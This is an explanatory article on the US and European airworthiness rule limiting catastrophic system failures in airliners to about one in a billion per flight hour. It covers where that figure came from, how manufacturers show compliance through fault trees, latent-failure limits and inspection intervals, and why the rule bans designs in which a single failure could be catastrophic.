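# Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures: how compliance is shown, and what an AI version would lack

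## What does the one-in-a-billion rule require, and where did the number come from?

In the United States, the main airworthiness rule limiting deadly system failures in large airliners is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It requires any system failure that would cause multiple deaths to be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as a probability on the order of one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹, per hour of flight. British regulators worked out most of the reasoning behind that figure in the 1960s, while certifying Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner. European and American authorities still use the figure.

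The rule takes effect through type certification. Before a new model of airliner can enter service, an aviation authority examines the design and, if it meets the standards, issues a type certificate that covers every aircraft built to that design. In the US, the authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose standards for large airplanes are in part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a parallel set called CS-25. A manufacturer that wants approval from both authorities has to meet both sets of standards, so the two sides have spent about 30 years aligning them. In both systems, the manufacturer must show, mostly by analysis, that its design complies.

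### The text of section 25.1309

The present wording comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), an amendment that took effect on September 26, 2024. The section applies to any equipment or system as installed on the airplane. It excludes the airplane's structure and handling, which have their own standards, but covers any system those standards depend on. For example, it covers the device that warns pilots of a stall, but not how the airplane behaves in one. Separate rules cover a few hazards, such as fragments from a burst engine rotor.

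Paragraph (b) sets the main requirements. Each catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. Each hazardous failure condition must be extremely remote, and each major one must be remote. (The next part of this section defines these classes.) A single failure includes any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. The two requirements for catastrophic conditions are separate, so a very small calculated probability does not exempt a design from the ban on single failures. If the loss of one part would bring the aircraft down, the design normally does not comply, however reliable the part is.

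The rest of the paragraph deals with latent failures, which nobody is told about when they happen. A backup pump might be dead for months before the main pump stops and somebody finds out. Manufacturers must eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical, and where they cannot, they must minimize the time such a failure can persist. Stricter terms apply where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer then has to show three things:

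- adding more fault tolerance is impractical;
- once one of the failures has happened unnoticed, the remaining chance of catastrophe is still remote;
- the probabilities of the latent failures involved add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

That 1 in 1,000 is the only numerical probability in section 25.1309. One in a billion does not appear there.

Latent failures were a large part of the reason for the 2024 amendment. Design standards had not controlled latent failures well enough, which contributed to accidents and incidents, and the FAA acknowledged that its regulations allowed it to certify an airplane in which a latent failure plus one more could cause a catastrophe. The amendment also wrote the single-failure ban into the section. In its 1988 guidance, the FAA had said more loosely that, in general, a condition resulting from a single failure mode could not count as extremely improbable.

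EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24*, issued in January 2020, before the FAA's rule, already contained the ban and nearly the same latent-failure provisions. The European and FAA rules differ mostly in wording. For example, the European text requires manufacturers to show that additional "redundancy" is impractical. The FAA used "fault tolerance" instead because it thought manufacturers might read "redundancy" as requiring a particular kind of design.

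### Failure conditions and their severity

A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors. Engineers judge it by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it, taking into account the phase of flight and adverse circumstances such as bad weather. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, gives two examples at the level of the whole aircraft: an unrecoverable loss of control, and the loss of all cockpit displays while the crew is flying on instruments. Many combinations of broken parts could lead to either one. The probability limit applies to the condition, so the manufacturer has to count all the ways it could happen.

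The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the advisory circular that accompanies the rule, sorts failure conditions into five classes and pairs each with a permitted probability. EASA's guidance uses the same scheme.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Permitted probability in words | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
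| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | On the order of 10⁻³ or less (no calculation needed) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or heavier workload, possibly injuries | Remote | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too burdened to be reliable, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the pilots | Extremely remote | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
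| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

Each step down the table from minor onward cuts the permitted probability by a factor of a hundred. The last column gives the average probability per flight hour, which is the chance of the condition occurring on an average flight divided by the length of that flight in hours. If an airplane's average flight lasts five hours and the chance of a condition occurring on it is five in a billion, the condition is exactly at the catastrophic limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

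Classing a condition as catastrophic rather than hazardous makes the requirement a hundred times stricter and brings in the single-failure ban. "Multiple" deaths means two or more. Any condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing also counts as catastrophic, unless more specific guidance says otherwise. Canada's regulator wanted every fatality treated as catastrophic, but the FAA declined, citing long practice and the need to stay aligned with Europe. The FAA had also proposed a note defining the "small number" of deaths allowed in the hazardous class as one, but dropped it after several manufacturers objected that this was too restrictive. Companies have interpreted "small number" differently depending on the size of the airplane, the number of people aboard and the size of the fleet, and the FAA will continue to accept that. Whether a condition must meet 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹ can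 therefore depend on an engineer's judgment about how many people would die.

### The binding words and the advisory number

Since 2024, section 25.4 has legally defined the probability terms in words, without numbers. A probable condition will happen at least once in the life of each airplane. A remote one may happen several times across a number of airplanes of the type, and an extremely remote one a few times across all of them. An extremely improbable one is "not anticipated to occur" in the whole operating life of all airplanes of the type.

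The number 10⁻⁹ appears only in the advisory circular, which states that its contents "do not have the force and effect of law". The circular describes one acceptable way of showing compliance, and a manufacturer may propose another. Bombardier and Garmin asked the FAA to leave the verbal definitions in guidance as well, where the agency could change them more easily, but the FAA refused. The draft amendment would also have generally limited the likelihood of each significant latent failure to 1 in 1,000 between inspections. Garmin argued that this could be burdensome because it would apply even when three or four other failures would also have to happen before anything serious resulted. The FAA moved that general limit into the circular as one possible means of compliance, and kept 1 in 1,000 in the rule only for cases where two failures together would be catastrophic.

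The FAA applies the 10⁻⁹ guideline flexibly. It treats a factor of three as still "on the order of" the limit, so a calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ can pass, and it may accept a larger factor case by case, because data on component failure rates are seldom precise enough for accurate estimates at this level. Meeting the figure provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance, and a calculation of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. For very simple and conventional installations, a manufacturer may be able to show compliance by engineering judgment, without calculating a probability.

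The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. An airplane has many such conditions, so the limit does not mean that an airliner may crash only once in a billion hours. The calculations also include no probability for pilots' mistakes, which the FAA does not consider feasible to quantify, and other standards cover structural fatigue in the wings or fuselage.

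### From Concorde to 10⁻⁹

The idea of a failure too unlikely to expect is older than any number attached to it. US airworthiness codes used "extremely remote" in this sense as early as 1945, and two sections of part 25 still do. In section 25.1309, the same phrase sets a limit a hundred times more permissive.

Early codes mostly prescribed particular features. Vincent quotes one that required guards on chain sprockets to keep the chain from jamming. This worked while each system was simple and self-contained, since the failure of one seldom affected another. Electrical power was the first major exception, because several systems needed it. Automatic landing equipment, which arrived in the early 1960s, had so many connections and dependencies that nobody could tell by inspection whether it was safe. Certification authorities began to specify a level of safety and leave the manufacturer to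 demonstrate it by analysis and test.

Work on Concorde developed this further. Staff of Britain's Air Registration Board, whose work the Civil Aviation Authority later took over, had been discussing the airworthiness of supersonic aircraft since 1956. According to *Progress Towards Certification with Concorde* (1971), a condensed lecture, the board set up a committee on the subject early in 1960, and the committee's work grew into a joint Anglo-French standard for supersonic transports.

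An appendix to the FAA circular sets out the reasoning behind that standard. British regulators took the probability of a severe accident at the time to be about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. They roughly estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems. For Concorde, then, severe accidents from that source should be rarer than one in ten million hours:

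10⁻⁶ × 1/10 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

This limit applied to all catastrophic failure conditions together. The Concorde standard assigned probabilities to the less severe categories but set no number for an individual catastrophic condition. For those conditions it relied on fail-safe design, which assumes that any single part will fail and ensures that the result is not catastrophic. Under that approach, it made little sense to specify how often a single failure might be allowed to destroy the aircraft.

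The last step came when the regulators carried the Concorde requirements over into the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, the national code. Certifying Concorde had taught them that analyzing every hazard in order to check the total against 10⁻⁷ was "onerous and somewhat impractical". They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems, and gave each an equal share:

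10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Europe's regulators, then working together as the Joint Aviation Authorities, published *System Design and Analysis* to match the FAA's 1988 circular. It states that the figure of about a hundred conditions is "assumed, arbitrarily". The guidance explains that with only an overall target, nobody could tell whether a design met it until engineers had analyzed every system on the aircraft numerically and combined the results. With a fixed share of the target for each condition, the people responsible for the brakes or the autopilot can check their own work without waiting for everyone else.

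Applying the limit to each condition separately is convenient, but it doesn't guarantee that the total stays within the original target. An aircraft with three hundred catastrophic conditions, each exactly at 10⁻⁹, would meet the numerical requirement but have a combined probability of 3 × 10⁻⁷, three times the original target. With thirty such conditions, the total would be well below the target. The total allowed also depends on how finely an analyst divides the conditions, because splitting one into two doubles the allowance.

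The starting figure is uncertain too. Vincent gives a different baseline of roughly four accidents per million hours worldwide in the 1970s, from all causes. A tenth of that is four per ten million hours, and on this account the regulators chose one per ten million, a fourfold improvement, because they wanted aviation to become safer. The Joint Aviation Authorities reached the same 10⁻⁷ from a baseline of one per million, requiring only that new designs be no worse. The two baselines may cover different kinds of accident, since the European guidance refers to "serious" accidents from operational and airframe-related causes. Either way, each input is a round number, so the result should be trusted only to about a power of ten.

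The United States set the safety criteria of section 25.1309 in 1970 and later adopted the British numbers in three stages. The first circular, issued in September 1982, attached numerical values to the verbal terms for manufacturers to use when they analyzed failures quantitatively. The FAA says its main aim at the time was to keep the growing number of safety-critical systems from raising the probability of a catastrophic accident. The circular sorted functions into three groups (non-essential, essential and critical), whereas the British had four hazard categories.

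A revised circular followed in June 1988, after work with the European authorities to align the two sets of requirements, but the Americans still had no formal "hazardous" class. According to MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability*, an explanatory article on the mathematics, both circulars gave the quantitative calculation only two ambiguous sentences, which companies and regulators interpreted differently. A committee of regulators and manufacturers then drafted fuller guidance, known as the "Arsenal" draft after the football club. Europe adopted the committee's changes in 2003. The FAA did not issue its own revision until August 30, 2024, when it added the hazardous class and the factor-of-three allowance. The value for a catastrophic condition stayed at 10⁻⁹ throughout.

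### What the limit implies for a whole fleet

Edward Lloyd and Walter Tye worked out what the limit would mean for a whole fleet in *Systematic Safety*, which the Civil Aviation Authority published in 1982. Ladkin (2024) reproduces the passage in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Lloyd and Tye took a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, for a total of 300,000 hours. They supposed that the type had a hundred possible catastrophic conditions, each with a probability exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The combined probability would be 10⁻⁷ per hour, so one of the conditions would occur about once every 33 years, which they thought close to "virtually never".

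Over those 33 years such a fleet flies about 10 million hours. MathPages restates the limit as a less than 1 in 100 chance that a single failure condition causes a catastrophe in 10 million flight hours. For a fleet of that size, the numerical limit fits the rule's wording well, because nobody anticipates an event with a 1 in 100 chance of happening in the whole life of the type.

Fleets have since grown. Ladkin found 1,115 Boeing 787s in service in 2024. At Lloyd and Tye's 3,000 hours a year, a fleet of about that size flies roughly 100 million hours, or 10⁸, in 30 years. For one condition at the limit, the expected number of occurrences is

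10⁸ hours × 10⁻⁹ per hour = 0.1

which corresponds to a chance of about 10 percent that it happens at least once. If the calculated probability was 3 × 10⁻⁹, still acceptable under the factor-of-three allowance, the chance is about 26 percent. And if the type has a hundred conditions at 10⁻⁹, the expected number of catastrophic failures over the life of the fleet is ten.

Ten expected catastrophes are hard to reconcile with a legal standard under which no such condition is anticipated to occur. Part of the explanation is that the standard applies to each condition separately, and a condition with a 10 percent chance of occurring is arguably still not anticipated. That defense weakens as fleets get larger. Boeing has delivered more than 11,000 aircraft of the 737 family. Ten thousand aircraft, flown at the same rate for the same 30 years, would accumulate 900 million hours, and a single condition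 at the limit would then be more likely than not to occur. The 737 family spans several generations with different systems, however, so few conditions would be common to all of them. For a fleet that large, the standard's wording is plainly stricter than the number, and only the wording has legal force. The FAA asks for a "sufficiently conservative showing" that the condition will not occur during the life of all airplanes under the certificate, but the 10⁻⁹ in its table does not change with fleet size.

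The figure of ten occurrences assumes that there are a hundred conditions and that each is as likely as the limit allows. The actual number could be lower, because a real design may have fewer conditions or be far below the limit on most of them. It could also be higher, because the FAA intends the numbers only for what it calls "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, and a mistake in the design itself has no failure rate to include in the sum.

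The FAA writes in the circular that the table's quantitative values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". It defends them with service experience rather than the arithmetic of the 1960s. It says it has left them unchanged because service has shown that fail-safe design, together with the circular's qualitative and quantitative guidance, continues to produce an acceptable level of safety.

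## How does a manufacturer calculate that a failure is rare enough?

A manufacturer calculates the probability of a catastrophic failure condition from the failure rates of the parts that would have to fail together to cause it. A single part may fail once in ten thousand or a million hours, often enough for engineers to have records of it, and multiplying a few such rates gives a number as small as 10⁻⁹. The multiplication is simple, but it is harder to find every combination of failures that could cause the condition and to establish how long a broken part can go unnoticed.

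Engineers call this work the safety assessment, and two voluntary standards from SAE International, an engineering standards body, describe it. *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the development process as a whole, and *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) covers the safety analyses. SAE first issued both in late 1996 and published the current revisions on December 20, 2023. The FAA accepts their methods as valid when a manufacturer applies them correctly.

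An invented airliner, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, shows how the steps fit together. Its average flight lasts five hours. Electronic channels carry the pilots' commands to the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up and down. Any one channel can do this alone, and each fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or once in 10,000 hours. A primary hydraulic pump moves the elevators, and a backup pump takes over if it stops. Each pump fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.

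### Functional hazard assessment

The functional hazard assessment starts from a list of what the airplane and its systems have to do. For each function, engineers ask what would happen if it stopped or went wrong, in each phase of flight and in bad conditions. This gives them a list of failure conditions, each with a severity class that sets its permitted probability. They do this before the detailed design is settled, because the effect of losing the elevators doesn't depend on how many pumps drive them.

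On the invented airliner, losing all elevator control would prevent a safe landing, so the engineers classify it as catastrophic. The 10⁻⁹ limit and the single-failure ban therefore both apply. Losing one channel while others still work is a separate failure condition and has a less severe classification. The assessment also determines how strict the checks on the system's software must be.

Everything afterwards depends on this list, because a failure condition that was overlooked never has its probability calculated. The list comes from service experience and engineering judgment, and the FAA wants manufacturers to discuss it with the authority early. The FAA also warns against judging functions one at a time, because two failure conditions that are each minor or major can be catastrophic together, and a shared cause could produce both.

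### Preliminary system safety assessment

In the preliminary system safety assessment, engineers test a proposed design against those targets before the company commits to building it. They use the failure conditions and a sketch of the architecture to determine how reliable each part must be, which parts must be independent, and which need monitoring.

Suppose the first proposal has two channels. The chance that a given channel fails during a five-hour flight is 10⁻⁴ × 5, or 5 × 10⁻⁴. If both work at takeoff and fail independently, the chance of losing both on one flight is the square of that. Dividing by the length of the flight gives the average probability per flight hour:

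(5 × 10⁻⁴)² ÷ 5 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour

This is fifty times the limit, so the design fails. With a third channel the calculation becomes:

(5 × 10⁻⁴)³ ÷ 5 = 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per flight hour

The third channel makes the loss two thousand times less likely, which brings its probability to one-fortieth of the limit without making any single channel more reliable. This improvement holds only if the channels fail independently. If a shared cause could disable all three, multiplying their failure probabilities would no longer be valid.

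The calculated probability also depends on flight length. In a MathPages example with three components that have the same failure rate, the result for a ten-hour flight is 10⁻¹⁰, four times higher than for the five-hour flight. A longer flight gives the remaining components more time to fail after the first one does. The FAA therefore has manufacturers estimate the average flight length from their own expectations and the history of similar airplane types. For airplanes approved to fly far from any diversion airport, manufacturers must consider the longest flight combined with the longest diversion.

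Dividing the chance of a catastrophe per flight by the flight's length in hours puts short-range and long-range airplanes on the same scale. According to MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*, regulators ultimately want to limit deaths per passenger-mile. Large airliners all cruise at roughly the same speed, so the chance of a catastrophe per flight hour is roughly proportional to that rate.

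### Failure modes and effects analysis

Once a detailed design exists, engineers work upward from its parts. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they list the ways each part or block of parts can fail and trace what each failure does to the system and the airplane. They also record how often each failure happens and whether anyone would notice. The channel's rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour would come from this step, by adding the failure rates of its power supply, processor, connectors and other parts.

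The analysis shows a problem with the backup pump. If the primary pump stops, the backup starts and a light comes on in the cockpit. If the backup seizes while it is idle, nothing alerts the crew, so this is a latent failure.

The FAA acknowledges that the method has limits. Modern microcircuits contain too many elements to analyze individually, so engineers often analyze a whole block by its function, which makes the results less certain. They can compensate by assuming that every failure of the block produces the dangerous effect. They also tend to identify only the dominant ways a part fails. For example, they could miss an intermittent short circuit that stops a monitor from detecting faults. Even a rare case like this matters when the resulting condition would be catastrophic.

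### Fault trees and Markov models

A fault tree works in the opposite direction. Engineers put the failure condition at the top and ask what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, until they reach failures whose rates they know. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient alone, and an AND gate joins causes that must all be present. Engineers use the finished tree to list the "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that produce the condition, and to calculate the probability of each.

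The tree for losing the elevators has two branches under an OR gate:

- all three channels fail on the same flight;
- the backup pump is dead and the primary pump fails.

Each branch contains at least two failures, so on paper the design complies with the single-failure ban. The first branch has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per flight hour. The second needs a different calculation because the backup may have failed weeks earlier.

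Suppose mechanics test the backup every 1,000 flight hours. Just after a test, the chance that it is dead is zero. The chance then grows steadily, reaching 10⁻⁶ × 1,000, or 1 in 1,000, just before the next test. Over the whole interval it averages half of that, 5 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying by the primary pump's failure rate gives the average for the pair:

½ × (10⁻⁶ × 1,000) × 10⁻⁶ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour

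Adding the two branches gives 5.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, about half the limit. Nearly all of it comes from the pumps, even though each pump is a hundred times more reliable than a channel. A fourth channel would therefore barely lower the total, but testing the backup more often would lower it almost in proportion.

Simple addition slightly overstates the total because it double-counts the rare occasions when both branches happen together. Engineers usually accept this because it errs on the safe side and an exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. With 30 cut sets, the exact formula has over a billion terms, according to MathPages.

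Fault trees become awkward when the order of failures or the timing of repairs affects the outcome. Engineers can then use a Markov model, which lists the states a system can be in (for two pumps: both working, only the first failed, only the second failed, both failed) and the rates at which it moves between them. Repairs move the system back toward the working state.

If two parts can both fail unnoticed until the same inspection, the chance that both have failed grows with the square of time, and its average over the interval is one third of its final value, compared with one half for a single part. But if the loss of both would be noticed immediately, mechanics would repair them before the next flight, and the one-third average would no longer apply. The Markov model handles either case by following the probabilities from flight to flight. The FAA recommends it only where fault trees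 are hard to use, because the number of states grows quickly with the size of the system.

### Inspection intervals and the rules on latent failures

The pump calculation assumes that the test is done every 1,000 hours. If the interval slips to 10,000 hours, the airplane spends far longer with a failed backup, even though the pumps are as reliable as before.

| | Test every 1,000 hours | Test every 10,000 hours | Limit |
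|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the backup is dead just before a test | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss of both pumps, averaged over all flights, per flight hour | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | On the order of 10⁻⁹ |
| Loss of both pumps once the backup is dead, per flight hour | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | On the order of 10⁻⁵ |

At 10,000 hours the average is five times the limit, which exceeds even the factor of three that the FAA normally allows. The chance that the backup has failed is ten times what the rule permits.

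The limits in the first and last rows come from the 2024 provisions on a latent failure combined with one other failure. If the average were the only requirement, the manufacturer could test the backup every 2,000 hours, or every 6,000 using the factor of three. The 1 in 1,000 limit requires a test at least every 1,000 hours, so in this design the inspection schedule depends on the latency rule and not on the one-in-a-billion figure.

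The argument for separate limits is that an average can hide a few very dangerous flights. On most flights the invented airliner has two working pumps, and the risk of losing both is negligible. On a flight with a failed backup pump, the risk is 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the catastrophic limit, and the people aboard don't know it. The last row limits the risk on such flights and the first row limits how common they can be.

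The FAA illustrates this with a fault tree of seven cut sets for an airplane whose flights last two and a half hours. Their probabilities, added together and divided by flight length, come to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is within the limit, but three of the cut sets still break the latent-failure rules. In one of these, a hidden failure has a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and 1,000 hours pass between inspections, so its probability reaches 4 in 1,000. The design doesn't comply, even though the other failure in that pair is rare enough to keep the combination's average probability within the limit.

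Because all the limits apply at once, a manufacturer has to trade one against another. If the surviving part fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the most the rule allows, the hidden failure can have a probability of only about 1 in 10,000, since the product must still be about 10⁻⁹. If the surviving part fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour, the hidden failure can have a probability of up to 1 in 1,000, which is its own limit.

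A manufacturer that meets every numerical limit still has to show that more fault tolerance would be impractical. The backup pump on the invented airliner, for example, could test itself before every flight. Both pumps would then have to fail on the same flight, which has a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² per flight hour, a hundredth of the rate with the 1,000-hour inspection. The FAA calls periodic checks "undesirable" where reliable monitoring is practical, so the manufacturer would need a good reason for leaving the self-test out. The FAA gives its own example of removing such a two-failure combination. After the crash of Lauda Air Flight 004, it ordered a third lock for the thrust reverser, which redirects engine thrust to slow the airplane on the ground, so that three failures had to coincide instead of two.

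For latent failures outside these two-failure combinations, the 1 in 1,000 figure is guidance, and the FAA allows exceptions. If meeting it would mean taking complicated equipment apart beside the runway, mechanics might do more harm than good, and checking the equipment less often in a proper workshop can be safer. The manufacturer then has to keep the interval between checks as short as is practical. The requirement to eliminate or minimize a latent failure does not apply if the system, with that failure already present, would still meet its probability target and, where it applies, the single-failure ban. The invented design would not qualify, because once the backup has failed, the system depends entirely on the primary pump.

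If the design still relies on the pump inspection, that inspection can become a legal obligation. The manufacturer lists the 1,000-hour test as a candidate "certification maintenance requirement", and a committee of experts decides whether it should become one. Approved requirements go into the airworthiness limitations section of the airplane's maintenance instructions. This was long-standing industry practice before the 2024 amendment made it part of section 25.1309. Because the calculation is uncertain, the FAA permits small adjustments to the intervals and, in exceptional cases, short extensions, but it would not allow a 1,000-hour interval to stretch to anything near 10,000 hours.

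The FAA cites Alaska Airlines Flight 261 to show how much these tasks matter. The airplane crashed off California on January 31, 2000, killing all 88 people aboard. A critical part of the mechanism that trims the horizontal tail had worn out faster than expected because it had too little lubrication, and the pilots lost control of the airplane's pitch.

### The final assessment and its data

The system safety assessment repeats the analysis on the finished design. It replaces the preliminary estimates with the best available failure rates and adds the results of ground, flight and simulator tests. The manufacturer submits the list of failure conditions with their classes and probabilities, the reasoning behind them, the precautions against common causes, and any maintenance tasks and crew procedures that the argument relies on. An aircraft safety assessment then considers all the systems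 together, since two that are acceptable separately might not be acceptable in combination. A later modification to the airplane must also be assessed, though the result may be only a short statement that the old assessment still holds.

Where possible, the failure rates come from the service history of the same or similar components in a similar environment. The FAA wants the "mature" rate, which leaves out both the early failures of new parts and the rise in failures as parts wear out. Using a constant rate simplifies the pump and channel calculations, but the results hold only if mechanics replace parts before they wear out. Where wear could contribute to a catastrophic or hazardous condition, the manufacturer must calculate replacement times and make them mandatory too.

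Some calculations also need the probability of an outside event, such as a fire or a strong gust. A manufacturer must normally assign a probability of 1 to conditions the airplane is designed for, such as flying in cloud. For other events the FAA publishes figures that manufacturers can use without further justification. It puts a fire in a cargo compartment at 4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight and a fire in a lavatory at 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

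Some of these accepted figures are very uncertain. For a flight condition that requires a stall warning, the FAA lists both a probability of 10⁻² per flight, based on in-service observation, and one of 4 × 10⁻⁶, from a 2017 study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. These differ by a factor of 2,500, and the two figures for an actual stall differ by a factor of 200. A manufacturer's choice between them could change the calculated probability of a catastrophic failure more than adding an extra channel would.

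Component data are usually better than that, but still imprecise enough to need the factor-of-three allowance. The allowance is smaller than it looks, because multiplying failure rates together also multiplies their errors. If both pumps fail twice as often as estimated, the probability of losing both rises fourfold, from 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2 × 10⁻⁹. That is still within the factor of three, but the chance of a dead backup also doubles, to 2 in 1,000, which breaks the latency rule. Doubling the failure rate of the three channels makes losing all of them eight times as likely, but the probability is still only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the one-in-a-billion limit.

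The FAA therefore supplements the allowance by telling manufacturers to treat uncertainty conservatively and justify their assumptions, data and methods. If they cannot validate a critical assumption, they should build in an extra margin or show that the conclusion holds even if the assumption is wrong. For a new kind of system, a manufacturer may have to start with short inspection intervals and lengthen them once service data come in. The FAA issued this guidance partly in response to a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, which had examined battery failures on the Boeing 787.

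### Pilots and mechanics in the calculation

Many designs depend on someone responding correctly after a failure. The FAA method includes no probability for human error, so it treats a human action as something that either works or cannot be relied on.

To count on a crew action, the manufacturer first verifies that the system gives the necessary indication in all the relevant conditions. Pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists then judge whether the crew would recognize it and could respond correctly in the time available. Complex cases may need simulator trials. If the indication is recognizable and the work is not excessive, the manufacturer assumes in the analysis that the crew succeeds. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

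The calculation assumes that a pilot who passes this review never makes a mistake. It assumes the same of the mechanic who tests the backup pump, so the table above treats every test as detecting a pump that has failed. If a mechanic missed a failure, it would last up to another 1,000 hours. The FAA asks manufacturers to consider reasonably likely errors and the consequences if someone performs an action badly or not at all, but this part of the assessment is qualitative and doesn't change the calculated probability. That probability can therefore remain very small even when a judgment at this stage is wrong, as happened with assumptions about pilots' reactions on the Boeing 737 MAX.

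### A disputed formula

MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, an undated article by a contributor to the latest revision of ARP4761, argues that the FAA spoiled the averaging method in its final 2024 guidance. The European version and the FAA's own 2022 draft gave a consistent procedure for a part that can stay broken over many flights. In that procedure, an analyst calculates the probability that the failure is present on each flight, adds these probabilities, and divides by the number of flights, N.

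The final FAA circular still describes this procedure in words, but the formula it gives for a part in an unknown state at takeoff is different. It takes the probability that the part has failed by the end of one flight and divides that by N:

[P(failed before the flight) + P(not failed before) × P(fails during the flight)] ÷ N

The criticism is correct on both points. The circular never specifies which flight its single-flight probability applies to, although the probability is much higher on the last flight before an inspection than on the first. It also sets this probability equal to the sum over all N flights, which is wrong if the sum is meant to count the flights on which the failure is present.

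The backup pump shows how large the error could be. An interval of 1,000 hours contains 200 flights. The most generous reading of the formula uses the chance that the pump is dead on the last flight, which is 1 in 1,000. Dividing by 200 gives 5 × 10⁻⁶, but the correct average is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher. If the interval is 10,000 hours, the formula divides 1 in 100 by 2,000 flights and gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ again, so skipping nine out of ten inspections would not change the result.

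Read this way, the formula measures how often the pump fails, but the danger depends on how often the airplane flies with a failed pump. MathPages gives the example of a hidden failure that occurs seven times in the life of a fleet. If each failure lasts ten flights, the fleet makes 70 flights on which one more failure would be catastrophic. If each lasts 10,000 flights, that number rises to 70,000, although the failure rate is the same.

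The defect in the published method affects conditions that include a hidden failure, if an analyst follows the averaging formula literally. The formula for parts that are checked before every flight is still sound, and it covers the three channels. The FAA's worked example of hidden failures also avoids the mistake, because it multiplies each failure rate by the full time between inspections. MathPages therefore goes too far in concluding that the published method cannot be used to show compliance. Since the circular is not binding, a manufacturer can propose the European formula instead, as MathPages recommends.

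The article also objects to the FAA's instruction for failures that matter only in one phase of flight, such as takeoff. The FAA has manufacturers divide the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight lasts. Suppose a system has a 10⁻⁸ chance of causing a catastrophe at each takeoff, on an airplane that averages ten-hour flights. Ordinary averaging gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which passes, but the FAA's method gives 10⁻⁸, which fails. MathPages argues that the FAA misunderstands the reason for dividing by flight length, which is that a long-range airplane takes off less often for each mile its passengers travel. The FAA says it wants to stop manufacturers from diluting a brief risk over a long flight. Both calculations are mathematically sound, and the choice between them depends on whether the limit should cap the risk per mile traveled or the risk during the dangerous minutes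 themselves.

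## Why must no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is?

Section 25.1309 forbids manufacturers from meeting the one-in-a-billion limit with a single, extremely reliable part. The main argument for the ban is that nobody can verify so low a failure rate for one part. A part that supposedly fails once in a billion hours may never have failed at all, so its rate is an extrapolation, and if the extrapolation is wrong, nothing else prevents the crash. If a second, independent part can take over, the first can fail in a way nobody predicted and the airplane still lands, so engineers learn about the fault during a repair rather than a crash investigation.

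*Planning for super safety* (2000), a Royal Aeronautical Society paper, starts from the premise that nothing can be free of failure, and ranks fail-safe design above every other safety discipline in aviation. According to the FAA, British regulators applied their 10⁻⁹ figure only to combinations of failures, not to single failures.

### Fail-safe design

In fail-safe design, engineers assume the failure of any single element, component or connection during any one flight, "regardless of its probability". This includes plugs and pipe joints as well as pumps. Engineers must also consider other possible failures on the same flight, including those that have already happened unnoticed.

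The FAA lists eleven techniques for making a design fail-safe. Three make failures rarer: well-made parts with limits on their service life, parts with proven reliability, and safety margins for unforeseen conditions. Redundancy provides a second way to perform a function, and isolation keeps the failure of one part from damaging another. Warnings alert the crew to a failure, procedures set out how to respond, and some parts are built so that people can check their condition. Designers can also limit the damage a failure does, or direct it along a less harmful path, as with landing gear that breaks away without tearing open a fuel tank. The last technique is to make the airplane tolerate foreseeable mistakes by the people who design, build, fly and maintain it.

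The FAA says that using only one of these techniques is "seldom adequate". In the invented airliner, for example, the backup hydraulic pump needs regular checks. Even a working backup won't help if the primary pump bursts and throws metal into it, or if both pumps use the same fluid and a leak drains it.

### The exception for failures nobody expects

The FAA allows a manufacturer to disregard a failure if "any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude" that it would not happen, except possibly alongside an unrelated failure that was itself catastrophic. Once the authority accepts the manufacturer's case, the event no longer counts as a failure under section 25.1309.

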